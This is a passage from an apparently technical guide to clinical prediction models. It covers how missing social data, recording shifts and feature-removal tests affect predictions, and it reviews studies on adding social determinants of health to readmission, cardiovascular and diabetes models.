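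In the same example, housing improves predictions less when the model already includes earlier admissions, because the two features are partly redundant. Of the unstably housed patients, 60% have an earlier admission, compared with 20% of the others. A model with no inputs, which gives everyone a risk of 16%, has an average squared error of 0.1344. Adding housing to that model reduces the error by 0.0064. Adding it to a model that already includes earlier admissions reduces the error by only 0.0035, a little over half as much.

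A frozen model can do as well as a refitted one. Of the 280 patients with an earlier admission, 120 (42.9%) are unstably housed. If the software runs the frozen model once with each possible housing value and weights the results by these shares, it gets 42.9% × 40% + 57.1% × 20% = 28.6%, the same as the refitted model's prediction. Josse and colleagues proved more generally that if a model is optimal for complete data and values are missing at random, averaging its predictions over the likely values of the missing field gives the best possible prediction.

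### When a fitted model improves without a feature

So far, the models have used the true risks. In practice, developers have to estimate risks from a limited number of patients, and each extra feature adds more to estimate. With too few patients, the model overfits, meaning it reproduces chance patterns in the training data that will not recur.

In the housing example, a training set of 50 patients would contain about four who are unstably housed and have no earlier admission. Their true risk is 20%, but the observed rate among four people can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A developer who used that rate as the prediction would often be badly wrong, and might do better to leave housing out.

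By a rough calculation, including housing improves predictions on average only when the training set has more than about 100 patients. If n training patients share a true risk p, the rate observed among them differs from p by an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. Averaged over all patients, this error is about 0.65/N for the four groups in the full model and 0.30/N for the two groups that remain without housing, where N is the size of the training set. Including housing therefore adds about 0.35/N of estimation error, but it removes 0.0035 of error that more training data could not. These amounts are equal when N is about 100. With 1,000 patients, including housing removes about ten times as much error as it adds.

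Real models have many more inputs, so they need far more data. A feature that added a tenth as much as housing does here would improve predictions only with more than about 1,000 training patients, and one that added nothing would always make the fitted model slightly worse. Penalties that shrink uncertain estimates towards zero can reduce the error added by fitting an extra feature, but not eliminate it.

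Missing and wrong values make the problem worse. Martin (2026) notes that existing sample size calculations for clinical prediction models assume complete data, and that missing values may increase the number of patients required. If only a quarter of patients have answered the housing question, 400 records provide 100 answers. Errors in those answers reduce how much the feature can improve predictions. A model trained on records that miss many housing needs, as the Chicago nurses' records did, would have a much weaker housing feature than the one in the example. If a model improves when housing is removed, that is therefore poor evidence that housing is unrelated to readmission, because the training set may be too small, or the recorded answers too inaccurate, for the model to benefit from the feature.

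### Why "missing at random" matters differently for prediction

Researchers who estimate causal effects have good reason to worry about why data are missing. For example, to work out how many readmissions a hospital would prevent by finding homes for its patients, they need the effect of housing itself. Their estimate can be wrong if patients who answered the question about housing differ from those who didn't. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. The usual rule is that it is valid if data are missing at random or completely at random. *A comparison of different methods to handle missing data* gives this rule for one common method of estimating treatment effects, and adds the condition that no unmeasured factor distorts the estimate.

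A prediction model has to give accurate risks for new patients. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* that this doesn't always require unbiased estimates of each feature's effect. In *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) add that statisticians devised the definition of "missing at random" with unbiased estimates in mind, so it may be less relevant to prediction. Shmueli (2010) observed that epidemiology pursues both explanation and prediction. This may be why researchers so often apply rules made for one to the other.

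Prediction and causal estimation can require opposite choices about missing data. A missingness indicator, an extra input that records whether a value is blank, can make predictions more accurate. But Sperrin and Martin (2020), in *Multiple imputation with missing indicators as proxies for unmeasured variables*, warn that naive use of such indicators can bias estimates of causal effects.

Suppose that half of the unstably housed and a quarter of the stably housed among the same 1,000 patients leave the housing question blank, whatever their admission history. The data are then missing not at random, because the chance of a blank depends on the missing answer itself. The 300 patients with blanks include 100 with an earlier admission, of whom 32 return, and 200 without one, of whom 24 return.

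A model that treats "blank" as a third possible answer would give these patients risks of 32% and 12%, which are the best possible predictions for them. The developers do not need to find out which of the 300 are unstably housed. Assuming that the data are missing at random would make the predictions worse. An analyst who did so would infer the missing answers from patients who responded and conclude that a third of the 100 patients with an earlier admission were unstably housed, when 60 of them were. The model would then predict 48 readmissions among the 300 patients, but 56 occur.

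Le Morvan and colleagues proved much more generally that, for almost any method of filling in blanks, a sufficiently flexible model trained on the filled-in data approaches the best possible predictions as the data grows, whatever the reason for the blanks. The filled-in value doesn't have to be a good guess. If the software enters an income of exactly $23,417 for every blank, hardly any other patient will have that income, so a flexible model can treat the number as a code for "missing". Josse and colleagues had earlier proved this for a constant value in a single incomplete field, but only for data missing at random.

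The theorem assumes continuous inputs, such as income, so it does not cover the many social fields that are yes-or-no. If the software enters "stable" for every blank in the housing example, the blanks cannot be distinguished from real answers of "stable". A model refitted to those data would give a risk of 25.5% to everyone recorded as "stable" who had an earlier admission, which is too high for those who really answered "stable" (20%) and too low for those with blanks (32%).

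The theorem also gives no guarantee for small datasets. Le Morvan and colleagues note that the function the model has to learn may have sudden jumps and may take a very large number of patients to approximate. When data are limited, multiple imputation can do better than methods that are optimal only with unlimited data, according to *R-miss-tastic* (2019), a guide to missing-data methods.

Even when data are missing at random, the blanks can help predict the outcome. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that estimates the risk of a severe brain injury and uses the patient's anticoagulant medication as an input. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say what drugs they take. If the injury alone determines who can answer, the medication data are missing at random, because the training data include the final diagnosis and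 the blanks therefore depend only on recorded information. But patients with a blank are still more likely to have a brain injury, and a model that ignores this will underestimate their risk.

The same missing values may also be classified differently once the model is in use. Sisk and colleagues point out that the outcome is available during development but not when a doctor needs the prediction. Values whose absence depends on the outcome could therefore count as missing at random in the training data but missing not at random in clinical use.

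Catoire and colleagues also studied 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, and their data show that a missing value can be informative. Of the 121 patients with no record of whether they needed extra oxygen, 40% turned out to have severe injuries, compared with 18% of those for whom it was recorded.

Even when values are missing completely at random, a frozen model can predict poorly. Josse and colleagues illustrate this with an input X spread evenly between 0 and 1, an outcome whose expected value is X², and a coin toss that decides whether X is missing. A model trained on complete data predicts X². If the software fills each blank with the average of X, which is 0.5, the model predicts 0.25. The correct prediction is the average of X², which is about 0.33. The error comes entirely from using the average of X in a nonlinear model.

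### Recording shift

A model that uses blanks to make predictions depends on hospitals continuing to leave the same fields blank for the same kinds of patients. A recording shift, which is a change in what staff record and for whom, can therefore make its predictions wrong. Catoire and colleagues use the term "missingness shift" for the case where only the probability of each pattern of blanks changes, while patients' circumstances and outcomes stay the same.

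Suppose the hospital in the housing example trains the model that treats "blank" as a third answer, then stops asking about housing, so all 1,000 patients have a blank. The model predicts a 32% risk of readmission for the 280 patients with an earlier admission and 12% for the other 720. Its predictions add up to 176 readmissions, but only 160 occur. The predictions are too high because the model learned these risks from training data in which a third of the patients with blanks were unstably housed, and now only a fifth are.

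The opposite change, in which every patient started to answer, would do no harm in this example. The model would use its risks for known housing, which would be correct for the new respondents too, but only because patients with the same housing and admission history have the same risk here whether or not they used to answer.

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated a case where neither change is safe. He created 20,000 artificial patients whose risk depended on two factors, one that doctors could measure and one that nobody recorded. Doctors measured the first factor in about half of the patients, mostly those whose risk was higher on both factors. He trained a model with a missingness indicator and tested it on another 20,000 artificial patients under four recording patterns.

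| Recording in use | AUC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.699 | Close to zero |
| Measured in everyone | 0.663 | 10 percentage points too high |
| Measured in a random half | 0.541 | 2 to 4 points too low |
| Measured in nobody | 0.500 | 15 points too low |

With recording unchanged, the model did better than one trained and tested on complete data, which reached an AUC of 0.663. The doctors' decision to measure revealed something about the unrecorded factor, so this result is consistent with the rule that removing information can't help. When the values were instead missing completely at random, supposedly the most harmless kind of missingness, the model still treated each blank as a sign of low risk, and its AUC fell almost to the level of guessing.

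A prediction model can cause such a shift itself. Groenwold describes doctors who order a cholesterol test only for patients they are worried about, so a missing result is a good sign. If a new risk score makes it obvious that cholesterol matters, the doctors may test more widely, and a missing result will no longer mean the same thing. He thinks this is more likely with a printed score chart, which shows its inputs, than with software that flags high-risk patients in the background. The meaning of missing social data could change in the same way if staff learn that a patient's answer about housing affects who gets a follow-up visit.

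Catoire and colleagues warn that developers can also create a shift before the model reaches a hospital, by filling gaps in the training data with measurements that will not be available when the model is used. Register data that the ward does not receive would have this effect.

One protection against changes in recording is to ignore the pattern of blanks when predicting, that is, to estimate E(Y | O) instead of E(Y | O, M). Catoire and colleagues describe a trade-off in which predictions that use the pattern are more accurate as long as recording stays the same, but correct predictions that ignore the pattern are unaffected by a recording shift. The "missing at random" assumption is useful here because standard methods such as multiple imputation generally need it, or a somewhat weaker condition, to estimate E(Y | O) correctly.

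In the housing example, earlier admissions are recorded for everyone, so the developers have the easier option of training a second model without housing on all 1,000 patients and using it whenever the housing field is blank. Its predicted risks of 28.6% and 11.1% would remain correct on average if the hospital stopped asking about housing altogether. While the hospital still asks, however, the second model predicts too few readmissions for the 300 patients with blanks, 51 compared with the 56 that occur.

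## How to test a model by removing groups of features

Researchers measure how much a model depends on its social inputs by removing them and checking how much worse its predictions become. The result depends on several choices in the test's set-up, so two teams with the same records can reach opposite conclusions.

### Setting up the test

Researchers should write down which features belong to which group before they see any results. Otherwise they can move features around, even without meaning to, until one group looks important. Some features are hard to place. Medicaid insurance, for example, is a rough measure of income, so if researchers leave it in the model when they remove the "social" features, the loss in performance will look small.

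A test that removes a field should also remove its missingness indicator, because the indicator can predict the outcome by itself. In *Bi-Axial Transformers*, DeVries, Christensen and colleagues (2025) gave models only the record of which measurements intensive-care staff had taken and when, without the values. The models still predicted deaths better than chance.

Testing a group of features as a whole is better than scoring each feature separately and combining the scores. According to *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023), adding the scores favours large groups, while averaging them understates a group in which only a few features matter.

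Researchers should train every version of the model on the same patients and test every version on the same separate group, so that any difference in performance comes from the features. Each patient's visits should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, since a model can otherwise do well by matching test visits to the same patients' training visits. Researchers should calculate averages and imputation rules from the training patients alone.

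Researchers can retrain the model after removing a group of features, which shows how much performance a hospital would lose if it never collected those data. Removing the features from a frozen model, one that is not retrained, shows what happens if the data stop arriving after the hospital has installed it.

Retraining takes more computing because researchers have to fit the model twice, according to *xplainfi* (2026), a guide to a software package for such tests. They also have to fit both versions well. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that errors in fitting the smaller model carry over into the importance score. DeVries and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the full data when they trained on reduced data. This saves time but may make the removed features look more important than they are.

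A model retrained without a group of features needs no replacement values, but a frozen model still needs an input for each removed feature. Filling in the most common value tests how the model would perform at a hospital whose software does the same. Entering a "missing" code is a fair test only if the training data included that code. Drawing values from similar patients tests how much the patient's own answers add to what the rest of the record suggests.

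The value that replaces a removed feature can change the result considerably, because it is still an input and can push the prediction up or down. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) used complete data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and hid every combination of four costly kinds of data, such as amyloid scans and spinal fluid tests. It then measured how much of the credit for each prediction a standard explanation method gave to the hidden data. The share ranged from 12% to 23% across five ways of handling the gaps, and was lowest with a missingness indicator.

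Researchers should repeat each test with several seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices, such as how to split the patients or where to begin training. Changing the seed can move the AUC by a point or two, which may be as much as the effect under study. DeVries and colleagues therefore repeated each test on five different splits.

Repeating the training with different seeds shows how stable it is, but not how much the difference in AUC between the two models would vary with other patients. Researchers can estimate this with a paired bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the test patients, in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all, then calculate both models' AUCs on that sample and subtract one from the other. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval to report alongside the original difference.

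In *A multidimensional clinical prediction model for early screening of recurrent spontaneous abortion*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed six groups of features in turn from a model of miscarriage risk and found that each removal made it worse. They had only 285 women, and they calculated their bootstrap intervals by resampling five AUC values, one from each part of the data. Those intervals reflect only the spread of the five values, so they are a weak basis for judging small losses in performance.

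### Which data to remove

| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one group out | What do we lose if only this group is unavailable? | Overlooks groups that duplicate each other |
| One group alone | How well can we predict from this group and nothing else? | Overlooks groups that are useful only in combination |
| Cumulative removal | How do predictions worsen as more groups disappear? | The curve depends on the order |
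| Scattered deletion | Can the model cope with occasional gaps? | Rarely removes a whole topic |
| Copied patterns | How would the model do with another hospital's gaps? | Cannot copy absence that depends on the missing answer |

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of features that are useful only in combination. Suppose two features are independent coin tosses and the outcome occurs whenever they differ. Together they predict the outcome perfectly, but either one alone is useless. Both would therefore seem unimportant if each were tested alone, but removing either one from a model that uses both would show that both are essential.

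To test how a model would perform at a hospital that has never asked the social questions, researchers have to delete the whole block of answers for every patient. Scattered deletion, which removes individual values at random, doesn't test this. If researchers deleted each answer to the 11 Cosmos questions with a probability of 50%, only one patient in 2,048 would lose all 11. The rest would keep at least one, and a patient's answer about rent gives a good deal of information about the missing answer on money.

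Scattered deletion also needs fairly complete data to begin with. Because their three hospital datasets were already 65% to 84% empty, DeVries and colleagues tested scattered deletion on smartphone recordings of people walking, sitting and climbing stairs.

A more realistic design copies the pattern of missing data at another hospital. For each patient with a complete record, researchers find a similar patient at the other hospital, matched on age, insurance and type of admission, and blank the fields that are missing from that patient's record. This preserves which fields tend to be missing together. The design cannot reproduce gaps that depend on the missing answer, because nobody knows what the other hospital's patients would have said. Patients with complete records may also be unusual. Kamalov checked for this by repeating his analysis on records that were incomplete to begin with, and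 got similar results.

### When two groups overlap

In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) created 1,000 artificial cases with three groups of ten features, here called A, B and C. B was almost an exact copy of A. The outcome depended mainly on the information that A and B shared, and less on C.

Leaving out A and refitting the model did not change the error, because B supplied the same information. Leaving out B instead did not change it either. An analyst who stopped there might discard both, but either one alone reduced the average squared error by 3.9, from about 5.1, while C alone reduced it by only 0.6.

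The order of removal has a similar effect on a cumulative curve. With all three groups, the error was about 0.2. If the analyst removes A first, the error stays at 0.2, then jumps to about 4.5 when B is removed too, so B looks essential and A looks useless. Removing B first reverses the conclusion.

Letting a computer choose the order does not solve this problem. Au and colleagues wrote a procedure that starts with the best group and keeps adding the next best. In 100 repetitions on different samples, it added A first 46 times and B first 54 times, and C always came second. Whether a single run ranked A or B as the most important group was therefore close to chance.

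Clinical records could easily contain groups of features that overlap, like the unpaid rent and emergency visits described earlier. Researchers who suspect an overlap should remove the two groups together as well as separately.

### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value, from game theory, removes the need to choose an order by averaging each group's contribution over all of them. The table shows the calculation for A, B and C, using rounded figures from the refitted models. Each row shows how much each group reduces the error when the groups are added in one particular order.

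| Order of adding | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A, C, B | 3.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| C, A, B | 4.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

A group's score when it is added first is the same as its result in the one-group-alone test, and its score when it is added last is the same as its result in the leave-out test. The Shapley value averages the group's scores over every possible order, so it includes both of these results and those in between. The three values add up to the total reduction of 4.9, and A and B have equal values. By the same calculation, housing in the earlier example has a Shapley value of about 0.005, midway between its contributions with and without earlier admissions in the model.

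In general notation, if v(S) is the reduction in error from a set of groups S, then:

Shapley value of G = average over all orders of [v(groups before G, plus G) − v(groups before G)]

Testing every combination of k feature groups requires 2^k models, so three groups need 8 models (counting the one with no inputs) and six need 64. Repeating the six-group test 50 times with different seeds and splits would require 3,200 models. This is feasible for groups but not for single features. The Australian readmission model had 32 variables, which would mean more than four billion sets. Researchers usually sample some of the sets instead, but Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) warn in *Feature Importance* that accurate results could still require thousands of refits.

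Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that the averaging is worth the effort. They show that a feature can get a large Shapley value even if the outcome does not depend on it, because it is correlated with features that do matter. A feature that matters can also get a low value if it has many near-copies, because they share the credit. They also question the relevance of how much a feature adds to poor models that no hospital would use, which make up most of the average. They recommend a slightly modified version of leaving features out, which is easier to interpret because it measures how much the error increases when a feature is removed.

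Their argument is convincing for decisions about collecting data. A hospital that wants to stop collecting A needs to know that the model would lose no accuracy as long as B remains, and a Shapley value of 2.0 would mislead it. The Shapley value is more useful for describing how much of a model's accuracy relates to social information, including information that other features duplicate. Readers can answer either question if a report gives the results for first and last place alongside the average.

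### Why shuffling creates impossible patients

A popular shortcut is to keep the trained model and shuffle one column of the test data, so that each patient gets another patient's value. If the errors increase, the model relied on that feature. This needs no retraining, but it gives misleading results when features are correlated.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men. The training data contain no such patients, so the predictions for them depend on how the software extrapolates, and the importance score is based partly on these meaningless predictions. In a social dataset, shuffling "lives alone" would create records of people who live alone in a household of five. Shuffling all the social features together would prevent that contradiction,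 but it could still create a record of a 24-year-old living in a nursing home.

The distortion can change how features rank. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on several features with known weights, and made two of the features strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks, which are flexible models, ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above one whose true weight was 20% higher. A simple linear model ranked them correctly because the simulated relationship was also linear, so the model extrapolated correctly.

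Shuffling can even make a useless feature look important. Ewald and colleagues describe a model with two identical features, neither related to the outcome, that predicts the first minus the second. The difference is always zero, so the features have no effect on the prediction. Shuffling one of them makes the difference vary and raises the average squared error from 1 to 3.

One remedy is to replace each value with a plausible one for that patient, so that a 24-year-old would rarely be listed as living in a nursing home. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a method that predicts the feature from all the others, then adds another patient's prediction error. But this measures what the feature adds beyond the others rather than how heavily the model relies on it. The difference matters for groups A and B. When Au and colleagues shuffled each group without retraining,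 the error rose by about 2.6, although leaving either one out and refitting had not increased it.

### Community measures and race after hip replacement

Some importance scores don't involve removing features. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, studied 105,336 patients who had elective hip replacements in Pennsylvania between 2012 and 2018. About 0.3% (roughly 300) died within 90 days. The researchers predicted these deaths with a generalized additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features.

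To measure a group's influence, they added up its features' contributions for each patient, dropped the total's sign, and averaged the result over all patients. For example, if a neighbourhood's income adds 0.3 to a patient's score and its walkability subtracts 0.2, the group contributes 0.1 for that patient. Dropping the signs before adding would give 0.5 and exaggerate the group's influence.

The community group described the patient's neighbourhood, with features such as median income, education, internet access and the shares of residents who lived alone or had no insurance. These features were weak individually, but the group's score was about eight times that of race and higher than the scores of age and sex combined.

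The score measures how far a group of features moves the predictions of one fitted model. If the group were removed, other features might make up for its absence, so removing the community measures would not necessarily reduce accuracy eight times as much as removing race. In a second dataset, on depressive symptoms in adolescents, Bosschieter and colleagues found signs that groups can make up for one another. All nine groups had sizeable scores, but a model with only the top three predicted almost as well as one with all nine.

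The ratio of eight may also depend on the number of features in each group. When features are highly correlated, this kind of model divides the credit for their shared information evenly between them. If race and four community measures all carried the same information, the community group would get four times as much credit as race without containing anything extra. Race and neighbourhood are correlated in the United States, though far from perfectly, so this probably explains only some of the gap. To find out what the community measures add, the researchers would have to refit the model without them. Even then, the result would apply only to area-level data, since the dataset did not include patients' own incomes.

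### CARMEN, with and without refitting

In *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested removal both ways on the same patients. Their model, CARMEN, has a large component that turns bedside monitor signals into a numerical summary, and a small classifier that uses the summary to predict an outcome, such as the length of a patient's stay in intensive care. For this test, they used 663 patients who had all four relevant signals: heart rhythm, pulse, arterial blood pressure and breathing.

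With all four signals, the AUC was 0.737. When Lee and colleagues removed blood pressure and refitted the classifier, it fell to 0.708. Removing any other signal and refitting gave an AUC between 0.733 and 0.748. When they kept the original classifier and removed a signal only at prediction time, the AUC fell by between 0.005 and 0.032, depending on the signal. The original classifier therefore did nearly as well as the refitted one. Lee and colleagues attribute this to CARMEN's training data, in which most patients had only some of the signals.

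Both versions left the large component unchanged. A fully retrained model might have made better use of the remaining signals, so the refitted result only approximates the effect of removing signals and retraining the whole model.

Testing both versions of a model on the same patients makes it easier to detect a small change in AUC. When Lee and colleagues removed blood pressure from the model, the AUC fell by 0.029. They compared both versions on the same resampled patients, and the 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.004, which excludes zero. If the two AUCs had come from separate groups of 663 patients, the margin of error would have been roughly ±0.06, too wide to distinguish the fall from chance.

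The study also contains a real example of overlapping inputs. CARMEN used three ventilator signals to detect low blood oxygen during surgery, and removing any one of them made no significant difference to its performance. At least one of the three must have been useful, because the model had no other inputs.

These results apply only to patients who had all four signals, who made up 6.4% to 16.6% of patients across the four tasks that predicted the outcome of an intensive-care stay. Doctors tend to measure arterial pressure continuously in patients they are worried about, so the 663 patients were probably sicker than the rest. A removal test limited to patients who had answered every social question would also have the problem of using an unrepresentative group.

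### Asking patient by patient

The designs so far give one answer for a whole group of patients, but a missing value may matter for one patient and not for the next. Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, developed Feature Sufficiency Analysis to check each patient separately. It has three steps:

1. Fill the patient's missing fields 100 times with plausible values, given what the record does contain.
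2. Run the trained model on each of the 100 completed records.
3. Compare the 100 predicted risks with the decision threshold. If they all fall on the same side, the available data are sufficient. If not, someone should collect more.

One model predicts which patients will need a ventilator for more than 24 hours after heart surgery, with a decision threshold of 28.5%. If a patient's 100 estimated risks ranged from 4% to 19%, all of them would fall below the threshold, and knowing the missing values would be unlikely to change the decision. A range of 22% to 35% crosses the threshold, so knowing them might change it.

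Jin and colleagues then revealed the features one at a time, starting with the most important. Half or fewer of the 12 features were enough for 86% of 1,848 heart surgery patients. In a second test, which predicted ten-year mortality in 2,689 people from a national survey, half or fewer of the 35 features were enough for 91%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are optimistic, because hospitals do not collect the most informative features first.

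All 100 draws can agree even when the missing data could change the decision. If the true chance of a change were 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time.

"Sufficient" means that the decision would be the same with complete data, but that decision may still be wrong. In the mortality test, the AUC was 0.87 among people who needed no more than half of the features, but only 0.46, no better than guessing, among those who needed more. Part of this difference probably comes from the method itself, because the second group is mostly people close to the threshold, whose predicted risks are so similar that they would be hard for any model to rank.

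If a prediction is still needed, the average of the 100 risks can be used. In most comparisons, this average had a higher AUC than a separate model trained on just the available features. The separate models fluctuated a lot when they had only a few features, although in theory they should do at least as well as the average.

A hospital could use this method, with caution, to decide which patients a nurse should ask about housing. The step that fills in missing answers assumes they are missing at random. Jin and colleagues found that their draws closely matched the true values, but they had hidden those values themselves, so the check could not test that assumption. The analysis also uses the trained model as its standard. If that model gives housing little weight because the records were poor, the analysis will classify the housing question as unnecessary for almost everyone.

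### What to report

A report should first state the feature groups, the data split, whether the researchers retrained the model, what replaced the removed values, the number of random seeds, and how many patients had complete data. It should then give at least the five results below, for the model with and without the feature group. All five are necessary because a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, if removing social data takes 30 patients off a follow-up list and adds 30 others, the list stays the same length, but 30 people lose their follow-up.

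| Item | What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Both values, the paired difference with its interval, and the spread over seeds | Whether the model ranks patients less well |
| Calibration | Predicted and actual numbers of outcomes, overall and at low, middle and high risk | Risks that are too low or too high although the ranking is unchanged |
| Errors at the decision threshold | Missed patients and false alarms, as counts, at a threshold chosen in advance | The practical cost of a small change in AUC |
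| Changed decisions | How many patients cross the threshold in each direction, and how many of them have the outcome | Patients who lose or gain care while the totals stay the same |
| Subgroup results | All of the above by social need, by demographic group and by whether the answer was recorded, with group sizes and intervals | Harm to a small group that the average conceals |

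## Comparisons of models built with and without social data

Adding social data to a Dutch model of diabetes and cardiovascular disease raised its AUC from 0.728 to 0.738 (Muizelaar, Haas and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying the Predictive Power of Social Determinants of Health in Cardiovascular Disease*). The study had unusually good data for this test because it linked medical records from the province of South Holland to national registers of income, benefits, housing and households. The social data therefore described the patients themselves.

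The study included 48,687 patients aged 30 or over who had a risk factor such as obesity, high blood pressure or raised cholesterol, but no diagnosis of diabetes or cardiovascular disease. Patients with several risk factors could have several records, so there were 58,627 records in total. The outcome was a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, within five years. The researchers trained XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees, on different sets of inputs and tested each model on the same 20% of patients.

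| Inputs | AUC | Change from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| All biomedical and social data | 0.738 | |
| Ten best biomedical and ten best social features | 0.738 | 0 |
| Ten best biomedical features | 0.729 | −0.009 |
| Biomedical data only | 0.728 | −0.010 |
| Social data only | 0.691 | −0.047 |
| Ten best social features | 0.687 | −0.051 |
| Age and the risk factor that brought the patient into the study | 0.659 | −0.079 |

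A gain of 0.010 in AUC means one more correctly ranked pair of patients in every hundred. The gain is small but probably real, since both models were tested on the same patients and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But the researchers got half as large a gain, from 0.734 to 0.739, through routine changes to the inputs. They dropped two income variables that largely duplicated others and replaced age in whole years with exact age. They also split the patients at random only once, so the results don't show how much the gain would vary with another split.

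Social data predicted fairly well alone but added little to the biomedical data, so the two must contain much of the same information. Age is one reason for this overlap. Patients who fell ill were on average about six years older when they entered the study, and several social features, such as receiving a pension or the ages of a patient's children, are partly measures of age, so they add little to a model that already includes age. Disability benefit and housing benefit for rented homes are less closely tied to age, and both raised the predicted risk, so they may account for more of the small gain from adding social data.

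A model using twenty features performed as well as one using the full set of more than 550. This is encouraging for hospitals without access to registers, since ten social facts are much easier to collect than a whole register. However, Muizelaar and colleagues ranked the features on patients they had held out from training. If they also tested the model on these patients, the result may slightly overstate how well the twenty features perform.

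### The "unknown" household

Household type was one of the influential social features. An "unknown" household type raised the predicted risk in combination with other features, while the known types had little effect. Muizelaar and colleagues suggest that a missing or unclassified registration may be a sign of instability or of social complexity that the other data don't capture.

If so, this is informative missingness in one of the most complete sources of social data available, and filling each blank with the most common household type would have destroyed the information. But the explanation is untested. The evidence is an attribution score, like the one for hip replacement patients, and the researchers did not retrain the model without the category. "Unknown" might also be common in particular years or practices where the linkage worked badly. Comparing these patients' ages, practices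 and dates of entry with everyone else's would help show which explanation is right. Until then, relying on the category at another hospital would be risky, because a household may be unknown there for different reasons.

The biomedical data contained similar signals. A recent height measurement raised the predicted risk. Doctors routinely measure height during weight management and heart disease checks, which they are more likely to offer to patients they are concerned about, so the model partly reflects which patients doctors were watching.

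### What one region and one measure leave open

All the patients came from one Dutch region, and nobody has yet tested the model elsewhere. Income may affect health differently in the Netherlands, which has universal health coverage, than in the United States, where some people avoid doctors because of the cost. The records also lacked usable data on smoking, diet and exercise. Smoking is more common among people with low incomes in many countries, so income may have been partly a proxy for smoking. If so, the gain could be smaller in records that include smoking.

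The results of the removal test also include only AUC, with no calibration results for poorer and richer patients and no count of the people a doctor would miss without the social data. In earlier research cited by Muizelaar and colleagues, SCORE2, a European cardiovascular risk score, underestimated risk among Dutch people of low socioeconomic position. A small change in AUC could hide this kind of error, as it did in the worked example with housing.

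### County data in intensive care

Yang and colleagues linked 54,380 admissions of intensive-care patients in Boston to county-level data and found no gain in AUC. For readmission within 30 days, a model using coded clinical data reached an AUC of 0.67 both with and without the county data. A model using only the county data reached 0.57.

All these patients lived in Massachusetts, and the researchers worried that their counties might be too similar to be informative. They repeated the test on 21,555 admissions from a national research programme with more than 35 hospitals. The AUC was 0.60 both with and without area data, and 0.53 with area data alone. Too little variety between areas is therefore a less likely explanation, although the national dataset had only seven area measures, each an average for a large postal region.

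Adding some county measures did improve calibration. For death in hospital, adding one set to all the clinical data cut the average error from 11 percentage points to 3, although the model then identified fewer of the patients who died. For readmission, a different set reduced the error from 39 points to 35. Only about 6% of these patients were readmitted, so a model with an average error of 35 points is still useless for estimating a patient's risk. Ordinary recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without adding any inputs, might well have reduced the error more than the county data did.

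### A vulnerability index in spine surgery

*Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery* describes a model that predicted an average readmission risk of 46% after neck surgery, when only 15% of patients were readmitted. The model overestimated risk because its training settings gave extra weight to the rarer outcome. Recalibration reduced the average error from 31 percentage points to 3.

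In one study, adding social data did not improve predictions of which surgical patients would return to hospital within 90 days. The study had 88 clinical variables for 1,015 patients, 157 of whom returned. Adding five scores from the Social Vulnerability Index, matched to each patient's home address, lowered the average AUC over 50 random splits from 0.646 to 0.635. In models trained on operations up to 2018 and tested on later ones, adding the scores lowered the AUC from 0.618 to 0.574.

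Overfitting could explain this fall, as there were fewer than two readmissions for each input. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Each random test set contained about 31 readmitted patients, far too few to detect a gain of 0.010 like the Dutch one.

In the surgeons' descriptive data, patients who were readmitted came from areas almost exactly as vulnerable on all five scores as those who weren't, so the index contained hardly any information about readmission. This points to a simpler explanation than the surgeons' suggestion that their clinical variables already captured much of the information in the index.

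### Nine social questions in a telephone survey

Kung, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning with Social Determinants of Health for Cross-Sectional Diabetes Classification*, also found very little gain from adding social data, despite having a much larger sample and individual-level answers. The data came from an American telephone survey of people aged 35 or over, with 179,752 respondents in 2023 and 161,092 in 2024. The outcome was whether a health professional had ever told the respondent that they had diabetes, so the models identified people who already had a diagnosis and did not predict who would get one.

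The researchers fitted a series of models with more and more inputs and tested them on respondents from 2023 whom they had set aside.

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nine social questions only | 0.60 |
| Age and sex only | 0.65 |
| Demographic data and the social questions | 0.732 |
| The same, plus financial access to care and health behaviours | 0.743 |
| The same, plus use of healthcare | 0.759 |
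| The same, plus other illnesses and general health | 0.811 |

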